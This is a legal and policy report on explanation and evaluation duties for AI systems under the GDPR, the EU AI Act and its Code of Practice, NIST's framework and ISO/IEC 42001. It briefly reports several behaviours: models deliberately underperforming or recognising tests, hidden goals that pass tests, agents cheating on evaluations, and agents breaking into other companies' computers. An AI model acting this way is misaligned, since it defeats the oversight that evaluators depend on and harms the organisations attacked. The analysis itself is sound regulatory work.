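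The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025) sets out seventeen questions that the Sofia District Court referred to the CJEU while hearing a phone company's claim against a customer over unpaid bills. One is whether Article 86 lets a court demand the "black box data, the source code and the algorithm" behind automated decisions. In December 2025, the CJEU rejected a second set of questions from the same dispute as manifestly inadmissible because the Sofia court had supplied too little information, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II* (2026).

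In another Sofia case, between two insurers, an expert witness used software to prepare a report. MLex's *Bulgarian questions on ‘high-risk AI’ reach top EU court* (2026) describes the software as simulating a road accident from data the expert enters. The court asks whether Article 86 requires a full account of the algorithm, or whether it is enough that the expert checked the result against professional experience. EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI*, which lists the case as pending, expresses doubt that the software is high-risk on a literal reading, because an expert witness is not a judicial authority.

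Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, wrote in May that neither C-806/24 nor C-245/25 could yet succeed under Article 86, and that both had problems besides timing. For example, phone billing is not among the Act's listed high-risk uses. The CJEU may well resolve both cases without interpreting the article.

### Can an adequate explanation be false about the model?

*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) argues that data protection rights under the GDPR give weak guarantees because they do not require an explanation to be faithful to the underlying model. The paper relies on a 2017 work for this claim. The claim is hard to reconcile with the CJEU's phrase "actually applied", because an explanation of a procedure that the company did not apply is not what the court described.

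The judgment does not make clear how far into a model's workings a truthful explanation must go. CK's case concerned weights and a final score, and nobody asked about a neural network's internal workings. Three letters the logistics firm might send the rejected applicant show where the difficulty starts.

In the first letter, the firm tells her that her CV would have scored 58, enough for a recruiter to read it, if it had said "manager" instead of "supervisor". The firm can check this by running the altered CV through the tool, and it makes no claim about the network's internal computation. If the figure is right, this is the kind of statement the CJEU suggested could be sufficient.

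The second letter gives her career gap as the reason, because the vendor's tests showed that gaps for caring lower scores by fourteen points on average. But when the firm fills the gap in her CV with work, her score rises only from 41 to 43. So although the average is correct, the explanation is wrong about her. It doesn't meet the judgment's standard, under which an explanation must be based on the person's own data and the specific result.

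The third letter goes to another applicant, whose score did fall because of a gap in work for caring. The firm writes that the tool counts months in work and deducts points for missing months. In fact, the network treats the mention of caring as a sign that the applicant is a woman, and lowers the score as a result. The letter therefore describes a procedure that the tool did not apply, and leaves out the basis for what may be the applicant's strongest legal argument, sex discrimination. It should fail too on the ordinary meaning of "actually applied", even if the firm believed it was accurate.

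A court would probably still accept some simplification. "The tool compares your CV with the job description" describes a neural network's computation poorly, but it would not mislead an applicant about anything she could contest. The judgment is best read as allowing an explanation to leave out the internal computation, but not to misdescribe it in a way that affects the person's ability to challenge the decision. The firm is therefore safest if it reports only what it has tested on her own CV.

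LIME and SHAP, two popular explanation tools, estimate how much each input contributed to an output. As *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* points out, a person who disputes their results is disputing an approximation of the model. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) reads Article 86 as calling for after-the-fact justifications of individual decisions, and scores such tools on properties that include faithfulness. But a tool can score well in general and still explain the applicant's 41 incorrectly. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues that people can deduce nothing tangible from current explanations of this type unless the developer also vouches that the model is simple or that the explanation stays stable for similar inputs.

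Górski considers technical explanations inadequate for another reason. A consumer who learns that being 55 contributed 40% to a rejection still doesn't know whether the lender was entitled to consider age. Górski would therefore read the right to an explanation as including a legal justification. That would help the applicant, provided the justification doesn't replace the real reason. The logistics firm could write that the job needed more management experience than she has. This might be a lawful and sensible reason to reject her, but it played no part in the decision if the tool marked her down for the word "supervisor" and nobody read her CV.

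## What must developers of general-purpose models know and document?

Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act contain the main duties of the company that trained the language model behind the CV-screening tool. Neither article requires the company to know how the model computes its outputs. The company would be the obvious one to hold to such a requirement, because it has the training data, the weights, which the tool's vendor never sees, and engineers who could study both.

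Article 53 applies to general-purpose models of every kind. Article 55 applies only to the most capable of them, those with systemic risk.

### The file for every general-purpose model

The developer must keep technical documentation of the model, including its training and testing, and give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request. The European Commission's *Article 53* also requires a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. The minimum contents of the technical documentation, listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI*, include the model's intended tasks, its architecture and number of parameters, the training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the origin of the data, and the computing power and energy used in training.

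Most of this concerns how developers made the model. Point 2(b) of Annex XI closely follows Annex IV's wording on the design of high-risk systems, but it leaves out "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms". That phrase is the best basis for arguing that the provider of a high-risk system must describe the rule its network has learned, and without it Annex XI does not support the same argument for general-purpose models.

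Both annexes mention "the relevance of the different parameters". In Annex IV the phrase probably refers to inputs and settings. That reading is harder to defend in Annex XI, where "number of parameters" a few lines earlier can only mean the weights. But Annex XI adds "as applicable", so a developer could probably comply by describing large groups of weights, such as those that process images, instead of each weight.

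The vendor gets a different set of documents. They must give it "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model, enable it to meet its own duties under the Act, and contain at least the items in *Annex XII*. Those items include the acceptable use policy, the architecture, the maximum input length, the licence and the provenance of the training data. The list does not include test results or known failures, so a developer could supply every item without telling the vendor whether the model handles translated CVs badly.

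The duty to provide a good understanding is therefore separate, and completing the list is not enough to meet it. The European Commission's *Recital 101* explains that companies need this understanding to build the model into their products and to meet their legal obligations. The vendor must document foreseeable sources of discrimination, so it has a decent argument for requesting any results the developer has on bias. Its argument for requesting an account of the internal computation behind a bias is much weaker, because it can do what the Act requires without such an account.

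A developer is exempt from both sets of documents if it releases its model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights, architecture and usage information, unless the model has systemic risk. Anyone can then examine the model's internals, but they can learn little from the weights alone about where the training data came from.

Under Article 53(6), the Commission can amend Annexes XI and XII to reflect technological developments. If methods for explaining a model's computations became reliable, the Commission could add them to the required documentation without proposing a new law.

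### Extra duties for models with systemic risk

Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, the developer of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The evaluation must include adversarial testing, such as red-teaming. The developer must also assess and mitigate systemic risks and their sources, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and other attacks.

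The second part of Annex XI requires developers to document this work, including the evaluation results, the criteria and metrics, and the method for identifying the model's limitations. "Where applicable", they must also describe adversarial testing, fine-tuning and the system architecture, including how software components "feed into each other". These components are parts that engineers put together, such as a content filter that checks the model's answers. They don't include the rules a network learned in training, so the architecture description need not explain how the model itself works.

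A developer could comply with all of this using behavioural evidence alone. It could also submit mechanistic evidence, because neither the article nor the annex limits "model evaluation" to testing inputs and outputs.

With no harmonised standard to follow, the developer can rely on an approved code of practice or show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. Independent experts prepared the code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta is not listed, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

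### How signatories have to test a model

The Safety and Security chapter contains the detail that Article 55 lacks. Signatories to the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) commit to identifying a model's systemic risks, evaluating the model, estimating the probability and severity of harm, and releasing the model only if they judge the risks acceptable. Every signatory must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.

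Measure 3.2 requires "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations. Its examples of methods include question-and-answer sets, benchmarks, red-teaming, simulations and human uplift studies, which compare how well people perform a task with and without the model's help. Nearly all of the examples yield behavioural evidence. The exception is model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a flaw, such as a hidden goal, so that they can study it through the model's outputs, its internals or both. The measure also calls for open-ended testing to find behaviour that nobody predicted.

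Signatories must conduct these evaluations with "high scientific and technical rigour", which Appendix 3.1 and the glossary divide into three parts. Suppose a model completes 10 of 100 hacking tasks in a simulated company network.

- **Internal validity** concerns whether 10% is the right figure for that test. A software bug might have lowered it, or the solutions to some tasks might have appeared in the training data and raised it.
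- **External validity** concerns whether the figure is a fair guide to what the model would do in a real company's network, which may have better defences or more careless staff.
- **Reproducibility** concerns whether another team with the same code and data would get a consistent result.

None of this requires the developer to know why the model failed the other 90 tasks, but the developer must try to rule out the possibility that the model could have completed them and held back. Appendix 3.2 commits signatories to using at least state-of-the-art techniques to minimise the risk of deception during evaluations. Its examples include fine-tuning the model, rewriting prompts, and giving the model better tools or more computing time.

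### The Model Report

The main record of all this is the Safety and Security Model Report, which signatories normally give the AI Office by the time they put the model on the market. Measures 7.1 to 7.3 set out most of its contents:

| Measure | What the report must contain |
|---|---|
| 7.1 | A high-level description of the model's architecture, training, capabilities and tendencies, and a specification of how the developer intends it to behave, including the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation) |
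| 7.2 | A detailed justification for judging the risks acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail |
| 7.3 | All evaluation results relevant to the systemic risks, how the developer ran and scored the tests, sample inputs and outputs, and the safety measures with their limitations |

A specification under Measure 7.1 describes how the developer wants the model to make decisions, but readers could easily think it shows that the developer knows how the model actually makes them. For example, a specification might state that the model puts safety ahead of a user's instructions, but only the evaluation results can show how far training achieved this.

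The justification under Measure 7.2 is the most demanding item because the developer has to argue from its evidence to a conclusion. Tests alone can support an argument that the model is too weak at hacking to be dangerous, or that its safeguards would stop it from helping an attacker. Passing tests would be weaker support for a claim that the model has no hidden goals, since a model with a hidden goal might pass them too.

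Measure 7.3 requires at least five random samples of inputs and outputs for each relevant evaluation. These let the AI Office see what a test was like and whether the scoring made sense, but they are unlikely to reveal rare failures. If a model misbehaves in 1% of runs, five random samples have about a 5% chance of including such a run (1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.049). The AI Office would need about 300 samples for a 95% chance. It can request more samples, and even without a request, the developer must include any run that materially informs the understanding of a risk.

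### Where the Code mentions explainability and internals

The Code does refer to a model's explainability, reasoning or internals in several places, though most of the references are examples or carry qualifications:

| Provision | What it covers | What a signatory has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Glossary, "internal validity" | Reasoning traces that represent the model's "inner workings" | Nothing specific, as this is one of eleven examples of how to support validity |
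| Appendix 1.3.3 | Lack of explainability or transparency as a source of risk | Consider it, where relevant, when identifying risks |
| Measure 5.1 | Quantitative safety guarantees, and transparency into chains of thought | Choose appropriate safety measures, of which these are examples |
| Appendix 3.4 | Evaluators' access to activations and gradients (figures showing how small changes would affect the output) | Provide it "as appropriate" |
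| Measure 9.2 | Causes of a serious incident | Report a root cause analysis, to the best of its knowledge |

The glossary entry is the most direct reference to how a model works. It suggests using reasoning traces that are "representative of the model's 'inner workings' and legible by evaluators". A chain of thought in plain English is legible but may not be representative, and whether written reasoning is faithful is disputed. A developer that relied on this example would need evidence beyond the trace itself that the trace is representative. Even then, the trace would serve to make a behavioural test more trustworthy, and the Code does not require an account of the model's workings for its own sake.

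Appendix 1.3.3 may matter more, because it lists "lack of appropriate model explainability or transparency" as a potential source of systemic risk, and Article 55 requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks "including their sources". A signatory that never considered whether its model's opacity contributes to, say, the risk of losing control would have a gap in its risk assessment. But signatories would not necessarily have to make their models more explainable. They could instead limit a model's access to tools or monitor it more closely, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

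Most tests can't provide the "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees" that Measure 5.1 refers to. If a model produced no dangerous answer in 3,000 random trials, a developer could say with 95% confidence that its failure rate on similar inputs was below 0.1%. But Measure 5.1 also requires safety measures to be sufficiently robust against attackers, who don't choose their inputs at random. A guarantee that held against attackers would have to cover inputs that nobody has tried, so it would have to come from analysing the model's weights or from restrictions outside the model, such as software that prevents it from sending data.

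Measure 9.2 comes closest to requiring an explanation of a particular output. After a serious incident, a signatory must describe the outputs that led to it and "the factors that contributed to their generation", such as the inputs and any safety measures that failed. If an AI agent attacked another company's computers, the developer could report that the instructions put finishing the task above everything else and that someone had left an internet connection open. This would help prevent a repeat, and it may be all the developer can find out. But it would not explain why the model attacked when another model with the same instructions and connection might not have.

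Another provision shows how little proof the Code requires that a developer understands its models. Signatories can skip some work, including independent external evaluation, if a new model is similarly safe to an earlier one and they have "sufficient visibility" into the earlier model's characteristics. Samwald and colleagues treat the visibility condition as met for every model that the signatory developed itself. That assumption is reasonable for the characteristics they name, such as architecture, capabilities and safety measures, but it would be much less reasonable if visibility meant knowing how the model computes its outputs.

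### Could "state of the art" come to require mechanistic evidence?

The glossary defines "state of the art" as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Best practice means the methods that developers of these models accept as the best at a given time. So a signatory can't defend an evaluation method just because its competitors use it too. This standard is stricter than Article 8's "generally acknowledged state of the art" for high-risk systems, because a method can be at the forefront of research before most of the field has acknowledged it.

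The standard developers must meet also changes over time. Under Measure 7.6, a material improvement in evaluation methods is a ground for updating a Model Report if it undermines the case for accepting the model's risks. Signatories must review their safety framework at least once a year and keep it at least state of the art.

If researchers showed that they could detect deliberate underperformance on tests from the activations of models as large as today's best, a signatory that still used only prompts and fine-tuning would struggle to claim that its techniques against deception were state-of-the-art. This is already a practical problem because some models show signs of recognizing that they are being tested.

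There are good arguments against reading the phrase as a requirement to use the new technique. Measure 3.2 also requires methods to be "appropriate for the model and the systemic risk", and the forefront of research can include several methods at once, some of them behavioural. If fine-tuning exposed hidden abilities as reliably as the new technique, the signatory could choose either. The chapter's preamble supports that choice, since it recognises alternative means that achieve equal or better safety with greater efficiency. Article 55 also refers to "standardised" protocols and tools, a term that hardly fits a technique only one laboratory knows how to use.

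The Code could come to require mechanistic evidence on a particular question once someone has shown that such evidence answers the question better than testing does. The phrase "state-of-the-art model evaluations" is much weaker support for a general duty to explain how a model works, because the evaluations are meant to assess capabilities, tendencies and effects, all of which a developer can measure without such an explanation.

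The AI Office would be the first to judge whether a method had become necessary. Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep track of why they chose their methods and provide those reasons on request. A developer that has tried a mechanistic method and found it unreliable therefore has good reason to keep the results.

### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

Following the Code "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance", according to its objectives. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, but it does not provide the legal presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard would.

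Signatories also have a lot of freedom in how they follow it. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a report by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, finds that evaluations of biological risk are hard to compare because developers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, complains that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations and calls for the EU to build the capacity to check them. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in late July.

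Official guidance has so far focused on who manages risk and who evaluates models. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the commitment on dividing responsibility for systemic risk within a company. The Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about evaluators' qualifications and independence. The AI Office does not seem to have published guidance on which evaluation methods count as state of the art.

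The Commission began enforcement soon after gaining its powers. According to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Developers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55.

The AI Office then sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about incidents in which their models had broken into other organisations' computers. It had found that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. The requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents.

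By late November the Commission had requested more details, including how the companies had changed their risk assessments. According to Uuk, it also wanted information about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Signatories should already have some of that information on file, because Measure 7.5 requires the Model Report to cover material changes in the risk landscape, and one of its examples is a chain of thought that has become less legible to humans.

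Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported that the Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December and that formal investigations could open before the end of the month. If they do, the Commission may have to decide whether the two companies' evaluations satisfied Article 55, and therefore what "state of the art" meant in 2026.

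## What does NIST mean by "explainable" and "interpretable"?

NIST's framework comes closer than the AI Act or ISO/IEC 42001 to addressing how a model works, although it is voluntary. Its chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) defines explainability as "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation" and interpretability as "the meaning of AI systems' output" in the context of the systems' designed purpose.

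In NIST's sense, a recruiter can interpret the applicant's score of 41 if they know it means a poor match with the job description. To explain the score, the vendor would have to describe how the language model turns the applicant's CV into a list of numbers and how the vendor's own network turns that list into a 41. Article 13 of the AI Act mostly concerns interpretation. ISO's vocabulary defines explainability in terms of the important factors behind a result, which someone could identify without describing any mechanism.

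### How much mechanism the definition covers

NIST doesn't set how detailed a representation of a system's mechanisms must be. A diagram with one box for each of the tool's two stages is a representation, and so is a complete trace of every activation. NIST suggests managing the risk from poor explainability by describing how a system functions in terms that suit the reader's role, knowledge and skill. The diagram might be enough for a recruiter, but it would be useless to an engineer trying to remove the nine-point penalty for career gaps.

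NIST calls "accurate but opaque and uninterpretable systems" undesirable, which is blunter than anything in the AI Act's articles. But NIST also accepts that organisations may have to trade interpretability against accuracy or privacy, and leaves that decision to them. So the vendor could keep its neural network and still follow the framework, provided it could justify the choice.

The definition also doesn't require the representation to be accurate, although an earlier NIST report did. *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which David Broniatowski wrote for NIST, describes explanation as an accurate account of the mechanism behind an output, often given in order to improve the system. It describes interpretation as relating the output to the system's purpose and the user's goals. The framework's definitions follow Broniatowski's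 closely but leave out the word "accurate". In a draft taxonomy from the same year, NIST (2021) treated both qualities as matters of perception, with explainability depending on whether people could easily understand a model's operations.

NIST also says, more briefly, that transparency can answer "what happened", explainability can answer "how" the system made a decision, and interpretability can answer "why" it did so and what the decision means to the user. This version is easier to remember but less clear, because it puts the reason for a score and the meaning of the score together under interpretability. A recruiter can know what a score of 41 means without knowing that the word "supervisor" lowered it.

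### Researchers use the words differently

Machine-learning researchers often use "interpretability" for what NIST calls explainability. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, for example, try to explain a network's behaviour by its internal computations, and are hardly concerned with what a score means to a recruiter.

In another common usage, from Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019), a model is interpretable if people can follow the model itself, and "explaining" means trying to account for a model they can't follow. NIST's guidance cites that paper but calls decision trees and rule-based models "inherently explainable", while Rudin would call them interpretable. Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, reverses NIST's short version, using interpretability for "how" and explainability for "why".

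These differences can cause trouble in a contract. If the logistics firm's contract requires an "interpretable" tool and adopts NIST's definition, the vendor might comply by supplying a good guide to the score scale, while a data scientist at the firm might have expected a model simple enough to read. The contract should state what the firm needs to find out, such as which changes to a CV would alter its score.

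### What MEASURE 2.9 recommends

The framework consists largely of numbered outcomes that organisations should aim for. MEASURE 2.9 is the most relevant to understanding a model. Under it, the model "is explained, validated, and documented" and people interpret its output in context. NIST's *Measure*, a chapter of the framework's companion Playbook, suggests ways to achieve this outcome.

The Playbook recommends inherently explainable models "when possible or available", such as decision trees and some kinds of regression. It also suggests comparing an AI system's risks with those of simpler or traditional models. The vendor could therefore build a plain scoring formula from a few facts in each CV and test it on the same 2,000 CVs as the neural network. If the formula matched recruiters' decisions 78% of the time and the network 79%, the vendor would have a weak case for using the network.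 If the formula matched only 65%, the case would be much stronger, though the vendor would still have to deal with the career-gap penalty.

NIST suggests several explanation methods for models that nobody can read directly, but warns that explanations "may not accurately summarize complex systems". It therefore recommends testing explanations for properties such as fidelity, consistency and robustness. It also recommends asking users and affected people whether the explanations are accurate, clear and understandable. Applicants can judge whether an explanation is clear but not whether it is accurate, so the vendor has to test accuracy itself.

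The Playbook's suggested records include the type of model, the training and evaluation data, the decision thresholds and the error rates for different groups. NIST also poses questions for organisations to answer in writing, such as what level of explainability or interpretability the system's purpose requires. Another question, in the guidance on security, is how an organisation will ensure explainability or interpretability if a third party created the AI. The vendor would struggle to answer that, because it depends on the language model's developer for information about the model's internals.

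The vendor may be unable to explain part of the system. The framework allows for this, since it recommends documenting any trustworthiness characteristic that an organisation will not or cannot measure, and the Playbook adds that the record should justify the omission. An entry such as "rule learned by the network: not known" is compatible with the framework if the vendor also records what it tried and why it stopped. But the vendor probably would not have achieved MEASURE 2.9 in full.

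### Four principles, including accuracy

Phillips and colleagues set out NIST's principles for explainable AI in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), also known as NISTIR 8312. The principles describe what makes a system explainable and do not oblige anyone to build one. They are useful for judging a bad explanation. Suppose the tool generates a message telling the applicant that her career gap lowered her score, when the real cause was the word "supervisor":

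| Principle | What it requires | Does the message meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | The system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes | Yes, it gives a reason |
| Meaningful | The intended readers can understand the explanation | Yes |
| Explanation accuracy | The explanation correctly reflects the reason for the output, the system's process, or both | No |
| Knowledge limits | The system operates only in the conditions it was designed for, and when sufficiently confident in its output | The message doesn't affect this |

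The third principle requires an explanation to be faithful to what the system did. This is separate from the accuracy of the decision itself. For example, a tool can rank applicants well but give false reasons for the ranking.

An explanation can satisfy the third principle by reflecting either the reason for the output or the process, and the two need different evidence. The statement that a CV would have scored higher with "manager" instead of "supervisor" gives a reason, which one altered CV can confirm. The statement that the tool counts months in work describes a process. Altered CVs could disprove it but not fully confirm it, because two different computations can produce the same scores on every CV tested.

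The Playbook's fidelity tests have the same limitation if the vendor measures fidelity by comparing outputs. The four-row table that could replace the small network described earlier has 100% fidelity to the network's outputs, but it omits *h*₁ and *h*₂ and doesn't show how the network combines them. That may not matter to an applicant who wants to know what would have changed her score, but an engineer who wants to repair the network needs the activations.

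Phillips and colleagues noted that measures of explanation accuracy were less developed than measures of decision accuracy. They also noted that the second and third principles can conflict, because a fuller account of a process may be harder to understand.

### Knowledge limits and MAP 2.2

The fourth principle concerns the system's own behaviour, so a tool that met it would not score a scanned CV that it couldn't read reliably, or would at least flag the score as doubtful. MAP 2.2, another of the framework's outcomes, instead recommends documenting the system's knowledge limits and how people may use and oversee its output, in enough detail to help those people make decisions.

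The vendor can do all of this without tracing the network's computations, and most of it with tests. For example, it could record that very few of its training ratings were for ship's engineers, and then test whether recruiters who have read this treat engineers' scores more cautiously.

Knowledge limits are harder to document for a general-purpose language model, which accepts questions on almost any subject and can answer fluently when it is wrong. Its developer can measure how closely the model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. For example, about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence should be correct. But good results on medical questions don't establish that its stated confidence will be reliable in tax law. The developer would have to state which subjects it tested and treat the rest as uncertain.

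### Which of the listed techniques work on language models?

NIST published a supplement to the framework for generative AI in July 2024, the Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1). Under MEASURE 2.9, it lists five techniques whose results organisations could apply and document. In principle, all five can be used on today's language models, but they differ a lot in the access they need and in what they can establish:

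| Technique | How it works | Access needed | Main weakness with a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual prompts | Change part of the prompt and compare the outputs | Ability to query the model | Covers only the changes somebody thought to try |
| Occlusion or term reduction | Remove words and see what changes | Ability to query the model | Can miss a cause that appears twice in the text |
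| Surrogate models | Train a simpler model to imitate the original | Many inputs and outputs | May give the same answers by a different rule |
| Analysis of embeddings | Study the lists of numbers that represent the text | The embeddings | Shows what information is present, which the model may not use |
| Gradient-based attributions | Calculate how small changes to the input would affect the output | Weights, or a developer who runs the calculation | Swapping one word for another is not a small change |

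Counterfactual prompts are the most dependable of these methods for a company without the model's weights, because the company can observe the effect of a change directly. If the model's answers vary at random, the company should run each version several times. Occlusion is nearly as easy but can mislead. If a CV mentions a career gap in both the summary and the work history, deleting only one mention may leave the score unchanged, even though deleting both would raise it.

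A surrogate is more plausible for a tool that outputs a single score than for a chatbot. The vendor could train a decision tree to imitate the tool's scores and measure how often the two agree. A small tree could not imitate everything a general-purpose model might write, but it might predict a narrow choice, such as whether the model refuses a request.

The vendor can examine the embeddings without access to the language model, because it receives the two lists of numbers and feeds them into its own network. It could test whether a simple program can predict an applicant's sex from the list for her CV. If so, the scoring network has access to that information. To find out whether the network uses it, the vendor would need another test, such as altering the part of the list that carries the information and recalculating the score. The vendor can also calculate gradients through its own network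 back to the list, but it would need the language model's weights to continue back to the words in the CV.

Embeddings and gradients provide some evidence from inside a model. But none of the five techniques, as ordinarily used, follows a computation step by step from input to output, as circuit analysis tries to do. The list also omits a language model's written reasoning. NIST published the list shortly before OpenAI released its first model trained to reason at length before answering.

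The Profile's other suggestion under MEASURE 2.9 is to document the model, including its architecture, training objectives, fine-tuning, data sources and limitations. Like the AI Act's Annex XI, this documentation mostly covers how the developer made the model.

### Has NIST revised the framework?

NIST does not appear to have published a revised version of the framework. In slides dated 27 March 2026 for an advisory committee, NIST (2026) listed the revised framework as work still to come. On its web page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, NIST describes version 1.0 as "being revised" and reports one related publication in April, a concept note on AI in critical infrastructure.

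*NIST AI RMF 2.0 update*, a page by the software vendor CallSphere, reports instead that NIST published a draft 2.0 on 8 April, with a profile for AI agents and a comparison with the EU AI Act. NIST's page mentions no such draft and dates the concept note to 7 April, so CallSphere may have confused the two. The CallSphere page also places Washington DC in Illinois ("Washington DC, IL"), which suggests that it was not carefully edited.

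In August, NIST still described the revision as in progress, and it plans to update the Playbook only after it has revised the framework. For now, an organisation that follows NIST should record that it used version 1.0. NIST could also change its definitions of explainability and interpretability while making the deletions the White House ordered.

### NIST's guidance on evaluating language models

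NIST's newer guidance on language models is almost entirely about how they behave. Much of this guidance comes from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates the most capable models. In January 2026 CAISI released NIST AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmarks. The announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the draft's advice on choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. CAISI acknowledges that these tests "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives" and expects to publish guidelines for other types of evaluation.

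A second document, NIST AI 800-3, concerns the statistics of benchmark scores. NIST used results from 22 language models on three benchmarks to show that a family of statistical models often measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. In a simple version of such a model, the probability *p* that a language model answers a question correctly depends on its ability *a* and the question's difficulty *d*:

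log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *d*

If ability equals difficulty, *p* is 50%. The formula can help an evaluator tell whether one model is better than another or just had easier questions. But *a* summarises a language model's answers and does not correspond to any part of the network, so two models with very different internal computations could have the same *a*.

According to the March slides, CAISI's own tests measure general capabilities, dangerous capabilities in fields such as biology and hacking, and the security of AI agents. CAISI built an imitation of Google's office software, filled it with realistic files, and tested whether attackers could hijack an agent working there. Another system searches automatically for stronger attacks, because models often look safer on fixed security benchmarks than they are against an attacker who adapts. CAISI has also studied agents that cheat on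 evaluations to get higher scores. Such cheating is a good reason to inspect what an agent did during a test as well as its final result.

Some of NIST's other evaluations exclude evidence from inside the model by design. NIST (2025) defines the systems tested in its ARIA programme, which assesses the risks and impacts of AI, as generative AI applications to which it has API access. An API lets testers send inputs and receive outputs, but does not normally give them the model's weights or activations.

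A more flexible draft followed in August. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own objectives. An organisation with access to a model's internals could probably include tests of them, but the announcement emphasises performance and real-world impact. On 24 November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the latest draft, which concerns how much AI improves people's performance. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US administration's new term for AI. Comments are open until 22 February.

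An organisation could follow all of this evaluation guidance and still have little to record under "explained" in MEASURE 2.9. It would have better evidence under "validated", and some of what it needs under "documented". *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) presents a first draft of a possible documentation standard. It is part of a project whose texts NIST intends to develop for submission to standards organisations.

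## What do ISO/IEC 42001 and its companion standards require?

ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to run a management system for AI, within which the organisation decides for itself how well anybody needs to understand a particular model. Unlike NIST's framework, the standard does not include having the model explained among its aims.

### What a certificate shows

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) is an identical Indian edition of ISO/IEC 42001. According to its introduction, an organisation that conforms to the standard can generate evidence of its own "responsibility and accountability" in its role with AI systems.

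The vendor of the CV-screening tool, for example, would set its own pass mark. If it required agreement with recruiters in at least 60% of comparisons between two applicants, a tool that agreed in 61% would pass, although tossing a coin would achieve 50%. An auditor might well question such a low mark, but ISO/IEC 42001 sets no minimum.

The vendor would also set the scope of its management system. It has to consider its legal duties and what customers and others require, and put the scope in writing. But it could still seek a certificate that covers a customer-service chatbot and leaves out the CV-screening tool, so a customer should check a certificate's scope before relying on it.

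### Risk assessment and the right to leave out a control

In the standard's risk assessment, the organisation first sets its own criteria for telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. It then identifies risks and assesses their potential consequences for itself, for individuals and for societies. It estimates how likely the risks are "where applicable", compares the results with its criteria, and decides which risks to treat first. A separate impact assessment covers what the system's intended use and foreseeable misuse could do to people, and the organisation uses those results in the risk assessment.

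Here, the vendor's tests with altered CVs would help it assess who might lose an interview over a career gap, and how often.

Next, the organisation chooses controls, which are measures that keep a risk in check or change it. Annex A lists 38 of them. The organisation must compare its choices with this list to make sure it has not missed a necessary control, then write a statement of applicability that names the necessary controls and justifies inclusions and exclusions. It may leave out a control if, for example, the risk assessment found it unnecessary. Finally, a designated manager must approve the treatment plan and accept the remaining risk.

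The arrangement is sensible for a standard that applies to any organisation, since a bakery that uses AI to forecast bread sales doesn't need the same controls as a hospital. But a poor risk assessment can justify leaving out the control that would have exposed the mistake. For example, the vendor could rate the risk of unexplained scores as low because recruiters make the final decision, and then give recruiters very little information about the scores. An auditor who knew that recruiters open only the five highest-ranked CVs should reject that reasoning.

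### The controls closest to understanding a model

Four of the 38 controls matter most for what people know about an AI system. Annex B adds guidance on each:

| Control | What the organisation must do | What the guidance suggests including |
|---|---|---|
| A.6.2.3, design and development | Document them, based on its objectives, requirements and specifications | The type of model, the training method, the presentation of outputs and the final architecture |
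| A.6.2.4, verification and validation | Define and document the measures, and the criteria for using them | Test methods, representative test data, acceptable error rates, and checks on whether people can interpret the outputs |
| A.6.2.7, technical documentation | Decide what each group of interested parties needs, and provide it | Intended purpose, instructions, technical limitations and test records |
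| A.8.2, information for users | Decide what information users need, and provide it | Purpose, accuracy, the need for oversight, and how and when to override the system |

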